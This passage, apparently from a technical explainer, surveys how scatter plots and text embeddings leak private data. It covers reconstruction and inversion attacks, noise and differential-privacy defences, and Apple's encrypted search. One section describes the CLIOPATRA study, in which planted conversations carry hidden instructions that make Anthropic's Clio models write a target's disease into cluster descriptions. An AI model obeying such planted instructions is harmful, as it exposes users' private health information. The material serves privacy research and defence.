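Medical papers often include a scatter plot with one dot per patient. Dimensionality reduction turns each patient's measurements, perhaps hundreds of them, into the dot's two coordinates. Some researchers also post the coordinates as a file so that others can redraw the figure.

### What PCA, t-SNE and UMAP keep

PCA (principal component analysis) finds the direction along which the records differ most, then a second direction, at right angles to the first, that captures most of the remaining variation. A patient's two coordinates are

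t₁ = (x − μ) · v₁ and t₂ = (x − μ) · v₂

where x is the patient's record, μ is the average record, and v₁ and v₂ are the two directions. Each coordinate is therefore a weighted sum of the measurements, and the plot loses everything about the record that these two sums don't capture.

t-SNE converts the distances between records into probabilities that two records are neighbours. It then moves the dots around, usually from a random start, until their closeness in the plot matches those probabilities as well as it can. The result shows who is similar to whom, but the gaps between clusters mean little.

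UMAP works in a similar way and keeps even less about distances. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021) showed in *On UMAP's true loss function* that it mostly reproduces which records are near neighbours and ignores how near they are. In one test, they gave UMAP 1,000 points spread over a flat, two-dimensional ring. Even though UMAP started from the correct layout, it squeezed the ring's band until it was almost as thin as a line.

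This distortion makes it harder to recover a patient's measurements from their dot. But it doesn't hide who the patient's neighbours on the plot are, which can be revealing if a reader knows one of them.

### Pictures and coordinate files

A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million places for a dot, so a dot's position holds at most

log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits.

A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels takes 6,272 bits at 8 bits per pixel, which is too many to store in one dot. But 20 bits are enough to give each of a million people a separate position. Real plots separate fewer people because similar patients' dots overlap.

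A file typically stores each coordinate in 32 or 64 bits, so each dot takes 64 to 128 bits. A picture can reveal a dot's position more precisely than to the nearest pixel, because drawing software often shades the pixels at a dot's edge according to how much of each the dot covers. *Privacy Leakage from a Thousand Words* (2026) shows that locations can be recovered with high precision from images of dot maps. If an attacker could locate a dot to within a thousandth of a pixel in each direction, the picture would reveal 40 bits per dot instead of 20.

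A coordinate file also contains information about each person in everyone else's coordinates. In PCA, every record slightly shifts the average and the two directions, which moves all the dots. Suppose an attacker has the exact coordinates and knows every record except one. If the known records outnumber the measurements and no measurement is redundant, the attacker can solve for v₁ from the known records and their dots. For PCA without rescaling of the measurements, the missing record is then

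x = m + (λv₁ − Sv₁) / t₁

Here m is the average of the known records, and S is a matrix that adds up how their measurements vary together. λ is the sum of the squares of everyone's first coordinates, and t₁ is the missing person's first coordinate. The attacker has every quantity on the right, so the formula gives the missing person's whole record, even if it has hundreds of measurements. The formula would fail on an ordinary image of the plot, because rounding to pixels introduces errors much larger than the tiny shifts it relies on.

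### Rebuilding the one missing record

Lumbut and Ponnoprat (2024), in *Investigating Privacy Leakage in Dimensionality Reduction Methods via Reconstruction Attack*, tested the same kind of attacker, called an informed adversary, on six methods. Their attack needs no formula. It uses a neural network and works in four steps:

1. The attacker takes a public image similar to the missing one, adds it to the known records, runs the same reduction method, and saves the coordinates of all the dots.
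2. The attacker repeats this with thousands of other images, which gives thousands of plots that differ in only one record.
3. A neural network learns to predict the substituted image from the coordinates.
4. The attacker feeds the published coordinates into the network, which outputs its estimate of the missing record.

The network expands the missing record's two coordinates into 16 numbers and condenses the coordinates of all the other records into 64, so that the other records don't outweigh the missing one. On PCA plots, this cut the error by about a third compared with an earlier network that treated all coordinates alike.

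Besides PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, the researchers tested three other methods. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) preserves all the distances between records as closely as possible. Isomap does the same, but measures distances along paths from neighbour to neighbour. Sparse random projection multiplies each record by a random matrix that is mostly zeros. PCA and Isomap give the same result every time, while the other four involve randomness.

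The researchers used 4,000 substitute images for training. Their data were handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and chest X-rays shrunk to 64 by 64. The attacker knew 9, 99, 199, 499 or 999 other records. The table gives the average squared error per pixel for digits when the attacker knew 199 records.

| Method | Involves randomness | Error |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | No | 0.037 |
| Isomap | No | 0.055 |
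| MDS | Yes | 0.074 |
| t-SNE | Yes | 0.074 |
| UMAP | Yes | 0.079 |
| Random projection | Yes | 0.082 |

Always guessing the average of all the digit images would give an error of about 0.067, if pixel values run from 0 to 1. By this measure, the attack did no better than that fixed guess against the four methods with randomness. The example images look slightly better for the attacker, since the reconstructions from t-SNE, MDS and UMAP somewhat resembled the originals when the attacker knew 499 or 999 records.

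The attack on PCA improved steadily with more known records, but the attack on Isomap got worse at 499 and 999 known records. Lumbut and Ponnoprat explain that each known record adds two numbers to the network's input, so the network needs more training plots and computing power to use the extra records.

The X-ray reconstructions were much worse for every method. PCA again leaked the most and random projection the least. The reconstructions still looked somewhat like the originals, but all frontal chest X-rays look broadly alike, and the researchers did not test whether the reconstructions revealed a patient's disease.

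They also tried adding random noise to the digits before reducing them, with 99 known records. Strong noise completely distorted the reconstructions from PCA and Isomap. Reconstructions from the other methods still looked like digits, probably because the network had learned to draw a digit whatever its input. This is weak evidence for the defence, because the researchers trained the network only on plots without noise, and an attacker who knew about the noise could add it to the simulated plots too. They also didn't measure whether the noisy plots were still useful. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even their weakest noise had a standard deviation of twice the difference between black and white.

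### Why this is a worst case, and what the failures mean

The attacker knows every record but one, so only that record is unknown when they try to reproduce the plot. A reader of a medical journal might know one or two of the patients, leaving hundreds of records unknown. Lumbut and Ponnoprat call their attacker unrealistic, but they chose it because a defence that stops such a well-informed attacker would also stop weaker ones.

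Randomness doesn't make t-SNE or UMAP a defence, although the researchers recommend methods with randomness where privacy matters. They showed only that one attack network, trained on 4,000 plots, failed, and it failed because every simulated plot began from a different random start. Scientists often fix the random seed and publish their code so that others can reproduce a figure exactly, and an attacker with that seed could run every simulation from the same start.

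The protection from random projection has a firmer basis. Its matrix does not depend on the data, so the other dots reveal nothing about the missing record. An attacker could work out the matrix from the known records, but would still have only two weighted sums of the missing record's values.

### What readers can learn without rebuilding a record

A dot's neighbours can reveal what kind of record it represents, even when the record is hard to reconstruct from the plot. Qiao, Ma and Fan (2025, *Federated t-SNE and UMAP for Distributed Data Visualization*) plotted 40,000 handwritten digits and predicted each digit from the labels of its ten nearest dots. The prediction was right 96.6% of the time with t-SNE and 96.1% with UMAP. If the labels were diagnoses, a reader who found a particular patient's dot could often guess the diagnosis from the diagnoses of the dots around it. Many medical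 plots colour each dot by diagnosis, so the reader could see it directly.

To find the dot, the reader needs some information about the person. Suppose, as an invented example, that a hospital publishes a PCA plot coloured by HIV status, along with the weights behind each axis. An employer knows that an applicant took part in the study and has his results for two blood tests, 2.0 and 1.5 on a standardised scale. If the first axis has weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and the second has −0.8 and 0.6, his dot lies at

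(0.6 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 1.5, −0.8 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 1.5) = (2.4, −0.7).

If only one dot is near that point, its colour reveals his HIV status. If the employer's test results come from a different day, several dots may fit. t-SNE has no such formula, but standard UMAP software can place a new record in an existing plot if the researcher shares the fitted model.

Outliers and small clusters make it easier to match dots to people. If only one patient in a study has a rare disease, the lone dot far from the others is probably theirs. *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data* (2021) includes a UMAP plot of a clinical trial, and zooming in reveals a small group of patients. De-identifying data under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, often requires removing such groups, according to the paper. A plot drawn from the full table can show groups that the released table leaves out.

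Interactive plots on the web also leak data through the page's code. A reader may see a patient's age or clinic only when hovering over a dot, but the code usually contains the hover text and exact coordinates for every dot.

A density map shows how many patients fall in each area of a plot. Even without individual dots, it can reveal facts about a group. *SMAP* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested a shared t-SNE plot with three hospitals, which contributed 546 health records between them. One hospital served a design institute, another a factory and the third a technology company. The first hospital used density maps to find where the factory's workers were concentrated, then read the records of its own patients in those areas. From these it inferred that the factory's workers were younger and had a lower body mass index, without seeing their records. The researchers designed the system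 for this kind of comparison, but an insurer could use the same method to learn about another organisation's staff.

### Plots that reveal the model behind them

A t-SNE plot can also reveal the type of encoder that produced the vectors and how it was trained. In 2023, Zhang, He and colleagues, in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Words*, trained thousands of image classifiers and used t-SNE to plot each one's vectors for 2,000 test images. They then trained another network to recognise the type of classifier from a small grey picture of the plot. On one set of photographs, it identified the correct type out of six 77% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing. When the attacker already knew the other training settings, it was right 93% of the time. It also identified which of two training algorithms had been used in 96% of cases.

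The attacker had only a screenshot of the plot, did not know which images the dots represented, and could not query the classifier. The attack worked despite t-SNE's random start because the overall shape of the plot revealed information about the classifier. Zhang and colleagues found that adding noise to the coordinates, or keeping only the largest values in each vector before running t-SNE, made the attack less accurate, but an attacker who adapted to these defences could still get around them. The study shows that a plot can leak information about a model, but it does not show that a plot leaks information about the people whose records are in it.

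### Reduced records shared between institutions

Hospitals can also use dimensionality reduction to pool data for training a model. Each hospital sends an analyst a shortened version of its records. To make the versions compatible, all the hospitals also shorten the same set of example records, called anchors, which the analyst is not supposed to see in full.

Suetake, Kawakami and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Data Integration via Kernel Methods for Data Collaboration Analysis*, tested what happens if some of the anchors leak. Their analyst obtained 300 images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2 and their shortened versions, and used them to learn how to reverse the reduction. The researchers then tried the attack on shortened images of the digits 3 to 9, which the analyst had never seen. They counted a reconstruction as successful if a classifier trained on real images recognised the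 right digit.

| Reduction | Numbers per image | Reconstructions recognised | Accuracy of the jointly trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 4 | 27% | 39% |
| PCA | 64 | 83% | 86% |
| Kernel PCA, a non-linear version | 4 | 19% | 33% |
| Kernel PCA, a non-linear version | 64 | 68% | 75% |
| UMAP | 4 | 14% | 46% |
| UMAP | 64 | 15% | 60% |

The 14% for UMAP is one in seven, the same score a classifier would get by giving every reconstruction the same label. UMAP therefore hid the digits from these attacks even with 64 numbers per image, but the jointly trained model was far less accurate with UMAP than with PCA. On pictures of clothing, the attack on UMAP did slightly better, at 19% with 64 numbers. Those reconstructions looked like typical items of a category, without the details of the original.

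PCA is easy to reverse because it is linear, so a few hundred known pairs are enough to estimate the weights. The leak also shrank sharply when each image was reduced to 4 numbers, so a scatter plot, which shows only 2 per record, would presumably leak even less to this attacker. The results for UMAP do not show that it is safe for medical records, because all three attacks were simple and the test measured only whether the digit was recognisable.

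### Clio: a map of clusters, not people

Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, uses embeddings to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. A language model first briefly summarizes an aspect of each conversation, such as its topic. An encoder turns the summaries into embeddings, and the standard k-means method groups similar ones into clusters. Another model writes a title and description for each cluster, and Clio displays the clusters on a two-dimensional map. A dot on this map represents many conversations, unlike a dot on a typical medical plot.

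Clio has four safeguards. The first model has instructions to leave private information out of its summaries. The system drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts. The model that describes the clusters has similar instructions, and a final model removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues also count information about small groups, such as a village of 100 people, as private. They tested the system on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. They decided against a formal guarantee such as differential privacy because it is hard to apply to free text.

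In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built and attacked a local copy of Clio. Their attacker knows a person's age, gender and at least one symptom, and wants to learn which disease the person mentioned to the chatbot. The attacker submits 49 fake conversations that mention the same details, so that their embeddings land near the target's. The fake conversations contain hidden instructions telling Clio's models to repeat the disease in the cluster's description. With a minimum cluster size of 50, Clio keeps the cluster only if the target's conversation joins the 49 fakes.

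The researchers mixed 100 artificial medical conversations, one at a time, into 1,000 real chatbot conversations. With Claude models running Clio, the attack named the right disease in 39% of cases, while a language model guessing from the known details alone was right in 22%. A more cautious version answered only when it found the disease in a description. It answered in 17% of cases and was right every time. The attacks often did better when other companies' models ran Clio, perhaps because Anthropic had written its instructions for Claude.

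Larger collections offered more protection. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious version answered in 26% of cases among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000, and its answers were always right. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes a real analysis that covered 250,000 conversations. The simulated system dropped small clusters based only on the number of conversations. The real system also requires a minimum number of accounts, so an attacker would need to spread the fakes over enough accounts to meet it.

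Annamalai and colleagues left Clio's final check out of these tests, examined it separately, and found that it missed serious leaks. They also disguised the leak as a request for a paper on the link between covid-19 and the disease, which most readers would not find suspicious.

When Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, questioned how feasible the attack was, and described improvements it was considering, including better filtering. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* reported a pilot in which three outside research groups designed studies and received the combined results. Annamalai and colleagues say that an outside audit for the pilot could not identify any users, but argue that it did not consider an attacker who both plants conversations and reads the published clusters. Their attack exploits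 the text of the cluster descriptions, so removing the map would not stop it.

### Federated and differentially private plots

Some methods let several organisations make a joint plot without pooling their records. SMAP, the system that the three hospitals used, splits the calculation between two outside computers. One receives only encrypted records, and the other receives only numbers masked by noise. The result is identical to an ordinary t-SNE plot of the pooled data, and the measurements stay private if the two computers' operators don't collude. The dots in the finished plot may still reveal information, so SMAP can show a density map instead.

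In Qiao and colleagues' federated approach, each organisation keeps its own records. The organisations jointly build a set of artificial records, called landmarks, that resemble the real data as a whole. Each organisation then sends a central server the distance from each of its records to each landmark. The server uses these to estimate the distances between all the records and runs t-SNE or UMAP on the estimates.

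A record can sometimes be worked out from its distances to known points. On a flat map, the distances to three known places not in a line are enough to locate a point. For records with nine measurements, like those in the SMAP hospitals, ten landmarks are generally enough, and Qiao and colleagues used 500 in their tests. So although the method hides each organisation's records from the others, it may not hide them from the server.

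They also offer a version with differential privacy. In their experiments, they added noise only to the updates the organisations exchange while building the landmarks. The distances computed afterwards come from the real records, so the guarantee doesn't cover them or the finished plot. The researchers also set the noise in proportion to the updates, rather than choosing it to reach a set level of privacy. They describe another option that adds noise to the records at the start and computes everything from the noisy versions, which would extend the guarantee to the plot.

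The noise made the plots modestly less accurate. In noisy t-SNE plots of digits split at random among ten organisations, the ten nearest dots predicted the right digit 94.4% of the time, compared with 96.6% for an ordinary plot. When each organisation held only one digit, the figure was 93.1%. The noise had a larger effect on finer detail. An image's nearest dot belonged to its true nearest neighbour 42% of the time in the ordinary plot, compared with 25% and 19% in the two noisy versions.

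Lumbut and Ponnoprat note that researchers have developed differentially private forms of PCA but have done little comparable work on most other reduction methods. Private PCA typically protects the two directions used as the plot's axes. Each patient's dot is still computed from their own record, so plotting it can reveal information about them.

A density map with noise added to the count in each square suits differential privacy better than a scatter plot does. If the layout is set without using the patients' data, adding one person changes one square's count by one, and noise of a few units can hide that change while leaving large clusters visible. With t-SNE or UMAP, adding one patient can also move others into different squares, so the researcher would have to make the layout private as well.

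## Adding noise to vectors or compressing them before sending

Search works as long as each vector stays in roughly the right place, while rebuilding a text word for word depends on much finer differences. A company could therefore try to alter its vectors just enough to prevent inversion, then store or send only the altered versions. The two simplest ways to do this are adding random noise and rounding the numbers.

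### Small noise against vec2text

Morris and colleagues tested noise on vectors from GTR-base. They replaced each vector φ(x) with

φ_noisy(x) = φ(x) + λε

where ε is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution and λ sets the noise level. They attacked 32-token texts with ten rounds of vec2text's corrections. They also measured search quality with NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when relevant documents appear higher among the first ten results.

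| Noise level λ | Search score (NDCG@10) | Reconstruction score (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

At a noise level of 0.01, search lost 2% of its score and the attack lost almost 90%. Ten times as much noise stopped both from working. Seputis and colleagues repeated the test on five of the search collections and found the same pattern, with the best balance at 0.01. They warn that the level needs careful tuning because slightly too much noise ruins search.

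Adding noise of size λ to each number in a vector of d numbers produces noise with a total length of about λ√d. For λ = 0.01 and d = 768, that is about 0.28, while most encoders produce vectors of length 1. The noise hardly changes which stored vector is closest to a query, because it points in a random direction, and in 768 dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to any particular query.

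The noisy vector still has room for the whole text. A standard formula from information theory gives the most information that a noisy signal can carry:

(d/2) × log₂(1 + signal/noise)

If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is added to each coordinate of a 768-dimensional vector of length 1, the result can carry at most about 1,460 bits of information about the text. A 32-token text needs at most 480 bits, so this noise level, which preserves search, doesn't rule out full recovery. At a standard deviation of 0.1, the limit drops to about 70 bits.

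### Rounding to 8 bits

Seputis and colleagues also tried rounding, which needs no tuning. Their first method scales each vector so that its largest number becomes 127, rounds every number to the nearest whole number, and scales the result back. A second method also shifts the numbers to use the full range of 256 steps, and gave almost identical results. The table shows results for the first method with GTR-base.

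| Collection | Search score before | Search score after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna (arguments) | 0.281 | 0.281 | 59.1 | 19.0 |
| FiQA (financial questions) | 0.207 | 0.206 | 38.5 | 16.0 |
| NFCorpus (nutrition) | 0.246 | 0.245 | 63.1 | 20.7 |
| Quora questions | 0.844 | 0.844 | 35.9 | 27.3 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.261 | 0.256 | 56.6 | 24.2 |

These drops are larger than the rounding error would suggest. If the largest number in a vector is 0.15, the steps are about 0.0012 apart and the typical error is about 0.0003. That is about a third of the 0.001 noise that lowered vec2text's BLEU score by only a tenth in the 2023 test. Perhaps vec2text is unusually sensitive to rounding error, or something else in the setup lowered the scores. Either way, a rounded vector of 768 numbers still holds 6,144 bits, about 13 times the number needed to encode the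 text.

Rounding is also predictable, so an attacker can round their own vectors by the same rule. The candidate matching described earlier works as before, because identical texts still produce identical vectors. Seputis and colleagues note that an attacker could train on rounded vectors or try to restore the lost detail, but they did not test either approach.

### Attackers who prepare for the noise

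*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who expects noise. The attacker can submit texts to an encoder service, but the service adds fresh noise of 0.01 to every vector it returns, so the attacker never receives a clean one.

In this setting, both the target vector and the vector of each vec2text guess contain noise, so the noise in their difference has a typical length of √2 × 0.28 ≈ 0.39. As the guess improves, the real difference shrinks but the noise stays the same size, so the corrector increasingly responds to noise.

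The researchers' attack, DAEI, first passes each vector through a network that removes some of the noise. Training such a network normally requires clean vectors as the right answers. A result in statistics called Stein's unbiased risk estimate provides a way round this. If y is the noisy vector, h(y) the network's output and σ the noise level, then

‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²

equals, on average, the squared distance between the output and the unseen clean vector. The term div h(y) measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input. A network that merely copies its input gets 0 for the first term and d for div h(y). Its total is dσ², which is exactly the average squared length of the noise it failed to remove.

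DAEI then trains this network together with vec2text's inverter so that the network keeps the details that help rebuild the text. DAEI also cleans the vector of each guess before comparing it with the target. Wang and colleagues trained on up to 7 million texts and tested on outputs of up to 32 tokens. The table gives BLEU scores out of 100.

| Attack | GTR-base | GTE-base |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2text on clean vectors, for comparison | 63 | 44 |
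| Vec2text trained on clean vectors, tested on noisy ones | 13 | 8 |
| Vec2text trained on noisy vectors | 19 | 12 |
| Noise removal, then vec2text | 36 | 27 |
| DAEI, with joint training | 49 | 32 |

DAEI recovered more than 70% of the BLEU score that vec2text reaches without noise, whereas retraining vec2text on noisy vectors helped little. Testing only the retrained vec2text could have suggested that the defence withstands a prepared attacker. On medical exam questions, a kind of text DAEI had not trained on, it scored 49 on GTR-base vectors, compared with 67 for vec2text on clean vectors. It scored 40 when the noise was twice as strong as in training. An attacker who doesn't know the noise level can estimate it to within about 1% by submitting the same text ten times.

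A real attacker may have an advantage over the one in this study. Anyone can download GTR-base and compute clean vectors. If a private service adds fresh noise each time, an attacker can submit the same text 100 times and average the results, which reduces the noise to a tenth. Averaging would also work on a stolen record if the company had embedded it repeatedly and kept the noisy vectors.

Noise of 0.01 barely affects candidate matching either. Suppose the right candidate is identical to the hidden text and the closest wrong candidate has a similarity of 0.9 to it. The right candidate leads by 0.1 on average, and the noise typically shifts this lead by only about 0.0045. The noise lowers the best similarity from 1.000 to about 0.96, but an attacker who knows the noise level will expect that.

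Studies disagree about how well another attack, ZSinvert, works on noisy vectors. ZSinvert searches for a text whose vector is close to the target and needs no training on the victim's encoder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) reports that it kept its performance at noise of 0.01, and that noise of 0.1 roughly halved its word-overlap scores but made the vectors useless for search. When Wang and colleagues ran it on noisy vectors, its reconstructions had vectors close to the target (similarity of 0.86 to 0.96) but evidently shared few words with the original text (BLEU score of about 1).

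### Differential privacy and a worked example

All these results depend on the attack. Differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn, however good the attack. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

Pr[M(X) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X′) ∈ O] + δ

for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one person's record and any set O of possible results. Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely one person's record can make any result, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 0.9, a result can be at most e^0.9 ≈ 2.5 times as likely with one record as with another, apart from that allowance.

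A vector database releases something about each record separately, so each vector needs its own protection. The inequality must then hold for any two records at all, which researchers call local differential privacy. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, when they point in opposite directions. For this largest change, Δ = 2, with ε = 0.9 and δ = 0.00001, the standard Gaussian mechanism adds noise to each number with a standard deviation of

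σ = Δ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε = 2 × 4.85 / 0.9 ≈ 10.8

In 768 dimensions, this noise has a length of about 10.8 × √768 ≈ 300, while the original vector has length 1, so a search on the noisy vectors would not return useful results.

The privacy guarantee requires the released vectors for a cancer diagnosis and a recipe to look almost the same, but search requires them to look different. Better noise would not remove this conflict. Totals over many people, such as the counts in a density map, largely avoid it.

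The noise of 0.01 used in the vec2text experiments is about a thousand times too small for this guarantee. For Gaussian noise, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities averages Δ²/(2σ²), which is 20,000 in the worst case, so epsilon would be above 20,000.

### Larger epsilons and distance-based privacy

Practical schemes relax the guarantee in one of two ways, and often in both. The first is to accept a much larger epsilon. At ε = 10, one record can make a result about 22,000 times as likely as another, which could turn a vague suspicion into near certainty. At ε in the hundreds, the formal guarantee rules out almost nothing. Any protection then depends on how difficult the attack is, which only experiments can measure.

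The second is to require less protection for records that differ more. *Differential Privacy for Text Analytics via Natural Text Sanitization* (2021) borrows this idea from research on location privacy, where a person might reveal their district but not their address. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) likewise describes it as a relaxation of the uniform rule. The condition becomes

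Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^(ε × d(x, x′)) × Pr[M(x′) ∈ O]

where d(x, x′) is the distance between the records, or in this case between their vectors.

With ε = 10, the factor for two paraphrases at a distance of 0.1 is e^(10 × 0.1) ≈ 2.7, so a reader of the released vector could hardly tell which one it came from. Two patient records that differ only in the diagnosis might be 0.45 apart, which raises the factor to about 90. For unrelated texts at a distance of 1.4, it is about 1.2 million. The guarantee therefore protects a text's exact wording much better than its subject, and may leave a diagnosis poorly protected.

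The usual way to meet this condition is the generalized Laplace mechanism, which adds noise z with probability density proportional to exp(−ε‖z‖). For a vector of d numbers, the noise has a random direction and an average length of d/ε. With d = 768 and ε = 10, even the weaker promise requires noise 77 times the length of the vector. Reducing the noise to the length of the vector takes ε = 768, which raises the factor for the two patient records to roughly 10 to the power of 150.

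### Why tests of ALGEN and Zero2Text disagree

Chen and colleagues tested noise and distance-based privacy against ALGEN and concluded that no defence protected the text while keeping the vectors useful. Kim and colleagues reported that Zero2Text withstands differential privacy remarkably well. The two studies' epsilons are on very different scales. Chen and colleagues used totals of 1 to 12, while Kim and colleagues used 0.25 to 4 per dimension, which adds up to between 384 and 6,144 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. The studies can be put on one scale by comparing the length of the noise with a vector of length 1.

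| Attack and encoder | Length of the noise | Reconstruction score | Usefulness of the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2text trained on clean vectors, GTR-base | 0.28 | BLEU 80 → 10 | Search score down 2% |
| DAEI, GTR-base | 0.28 | BLEU 63 (vec2text, no noise) → 49 | Not measured |
| ALGEN, OpenAI ada-002 | 0.39 | Rouge-L 38 → 36 | Accuracy 74.5% → 67% |
| ALGEN, OpenAI ada-002 | 2.0 | Rouge-L 38 → 21 | Accuracy 74.5% → 49.5% |
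| Zero2Text, OpenAI 3-small | 1 | Rouge-L 26 → 23 | Not measured |
| Zero2Text, OpenAI 3-small | 4 | Rouge-L 26 → 14 | Not measured |
| ALGEN, OpenAI ada-002, ε = 12 | 128 | Rouge-L 38 → 11 | Unclear |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the attacks. Vec2text's decoder fails on inputs unlike its training data. Zero2Text has no such decoder. It ranks candidates by their similarity to the target, and random noise lowers every similarity by about the same proportion, so the ranking changes little. ALGEN's scores change little at low noise levels, partly because they are modest even without noise.

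The studies also measured usefulness differently. The accuracy figures in the table are for SNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They come from only 200 test examples, so chance can shift them by about three points. Judging whether tweets are positive or negative is easier. With noise of length 2, ALGEN's score on tweets fell from 17 to 7 (random vectors score 5), while a classifier's accuracy did not fall. A company that only needs to know how customers feel could therefore add far more noise than one that needs search.

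The last row contradicts Chen and colleagues' conclusion. At the epsilons they tested, ALGEN scored 11 to 13 on SNLI texts, and random vectors scored 12, so the attack recovered nothing measurable. They also report that classifiers kept almost their normal accuracy at ε = 12, which is hard to reconcile with noise many times longer than the vector. The classification tests may have used weaker noise. If so, they don't show that vectors remain usable at this level of protection.

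### Putting noise where the sensitive information is

*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, from February 2026, proposes a system called SPARSE that adds most noise to the parts of a vector that reveal what the user wants to hide. It works in three steps:

1. The user lists the sensitive words, such as names or symptoms. SPARSE collects sentences that contain them and makes a copy of each sentence without them.
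2. A small classifier learns to tell the two sets of vectors apart while using as few dimensions as possible. Each dimension i gets a weight mᵢ, which is high if the classifier needs it.
3. SPARSE adds Laplace noise stretched according to the weights. A dimension with a weight of 4 gets twice as much noise as one with a weight of 1, and the weights always add up to the same total.

The researchers ran vec2text on the protected GTR-base vectors and measured the share of sensitive words it recovered. The table compares SPARSE with ordinary Laplace noise, both at an epsilon of 10.

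| Data | Sensitive words recovered: no noise | Ordinary noise | SPARSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (STS12) | 60% | 22% | 19% |
| Quora questions | 89% | 57% | 34% |
| Hospital notes: patient's sex | 88% | 43% | 28% |
| Hospital notes: diseases | 70% | 23% | 18% |
| Hospital notes: symptoms | 83% | 38% | 29% |

SPARSE also kept the vectors more useful. On Quora questions, the search score was 82 out of 100 with SPARSE and 70 with ordinary noise, compared with 84 without protection. The advantage was small on some collections and disappeared on others. On one set of sentence pairs at ε = 30, vec2text recovered more of the sensitive words with SPARSE (15%) than with ordinary noise (11%).

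How well SPARSE protected the text again depended on the attack. On the STS12 sentences at ε = 5, vec2text recovered 4% of the sensitive words from SPARSE vectors, while a simple network that predicts individual words recovered 18%, even though it was the weaker attack on unprotected vectors. An attacker who worked out which dimensions carry the most noise could also rely on the less noisy ones.

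The epsilon values are hard to interpret. With ordinary Laplace noise, ε = 10 should add noise about 77 times as long as a 768-number vector of length 1, yet the protected vectors remained useful. Either the original vectors were much longer than 1 or the researchers scaled the noise. The formal guarantee also weakens with distance, and its distance measure counts differences in low-weight dimensions much more heavily. A weight of zero is replaced with 0.000001, so a difference in that dimension counts 1,000 times as much as it would at a weight of 1. The guarantee therefore provides almost no protection for facts stored there.

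SPARSE depends on the user naming everything sensitive in advance. When the researchers protected individual weekdays, recovery of the chosen word fell by 76%, of similar words by 46% and of unrelated words by only 12%. A clinic that listed diseases but not employers would leave employers largely exposed. The researchers warn that people whose sensitive attributes are missing from the list may get less protection.

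### Secret rotations and scaling

A company could also transform all its vectors with a secret key, for example by rotating them with a secret matrix R. Search works as before, because a rotation preserves lengths and angles:

(uR) · (vR) = u · v

Someone who steals the rotated vectors cannot feed them into an ordinary vec2text model or compare them directly with their own candidates. But rotation preserves angles, so the thief can still tell which records are duplicates or similar and how large each group is.

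A thief who knows some of the texts and can use the original encoder can also undo the rotation. Each known text gives one equation for R, and 768 independent equations determine the rotation of a 768-number vector. Weaker secrets can be recovered from fewer known texts. If the company multiplies each position by its own secret factor, a single known text reveals all the factors, because the thief can divide the stored numbers by the original ones. If the company shuffles the positions instead, one known text is again enough, because the thief can match equal numbers in the two versions.

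A thief without the encoder can treat the rotated vectors as the output of an unfamiliar encoder. ALGEN still works on them, because the map it fits becomes R⁻¹W instead of W, which undoes the rotation. Vec2vec doesn't need known texts, and a rotation should be easier for it than translating between different encoders, because rotating the vectors leaves their arrangement unchanged.

Chen and colleagues tested two such defences against ALGEN. One, WET, is a watermark designed to detect copying of an embedding service, and it multiplies vectors by a secret matrix. The other shuffles the positions in the vectors. For vectors from OpenAI's ada-002, WET lowered ALGEN's Rouge-L from 38 to 32 but also reduced SNLI accuracy from 74.5% to 64.5%. Shuffling lowered Rouge-L to 34 and accuracy to 72%. The translated vectors were as close to the correct ones after shuffling as before, as the algebra predicts,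 so the small drop in Rouge-L probably doesn't indicate real protection.

A company could prevent these attacks by giving every record its own secret rotation. The angles between records would then carry no information, so a server without the keys could no longer search the records.

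## Apple's photo search: sending an encrypted embedding

Apple's Enhanced Visual Search encrypts each embedding with a key that stays on the user's device, and Apple's server can search with the encrypted embedding. The feature lets people find photos on an iPhone, iPad or Mac by typing the name of a landmark, even if the photos have no saved location. Apple's list of landmarks is too big to store on a phone, so the device has to query a server to identify what a photo shows. Apple described the system in October 2024 in *Combining Machine Learning and Homomorphic Encryption in the Apple Ecosystem*. Its search method comes from *Wally* (Asi, Boemer and colleagues, 2024). *Wally* assumes that a server could invert a photo's embedding, so it does not rely on the embedding itself to hide the photo.

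### From a photo to an encrypted query

A search takes seven steps:

1. A model on the device looks for a region of the photo that may contain a landmark.
2. If it finds one, the device computes an embedding of that region and rounds each number to 8 bits to keep the request small.
3. Apple has divided its landmark index into clusters, called shards. The device compares the embedding with a stored list of the shards' centres and picks the nearest.
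4. The device encrypts the embedding and attaches the shard's number. It also prepares decoy queries.
5. A relay run by another company passes the queries to Apple without the device's network address.
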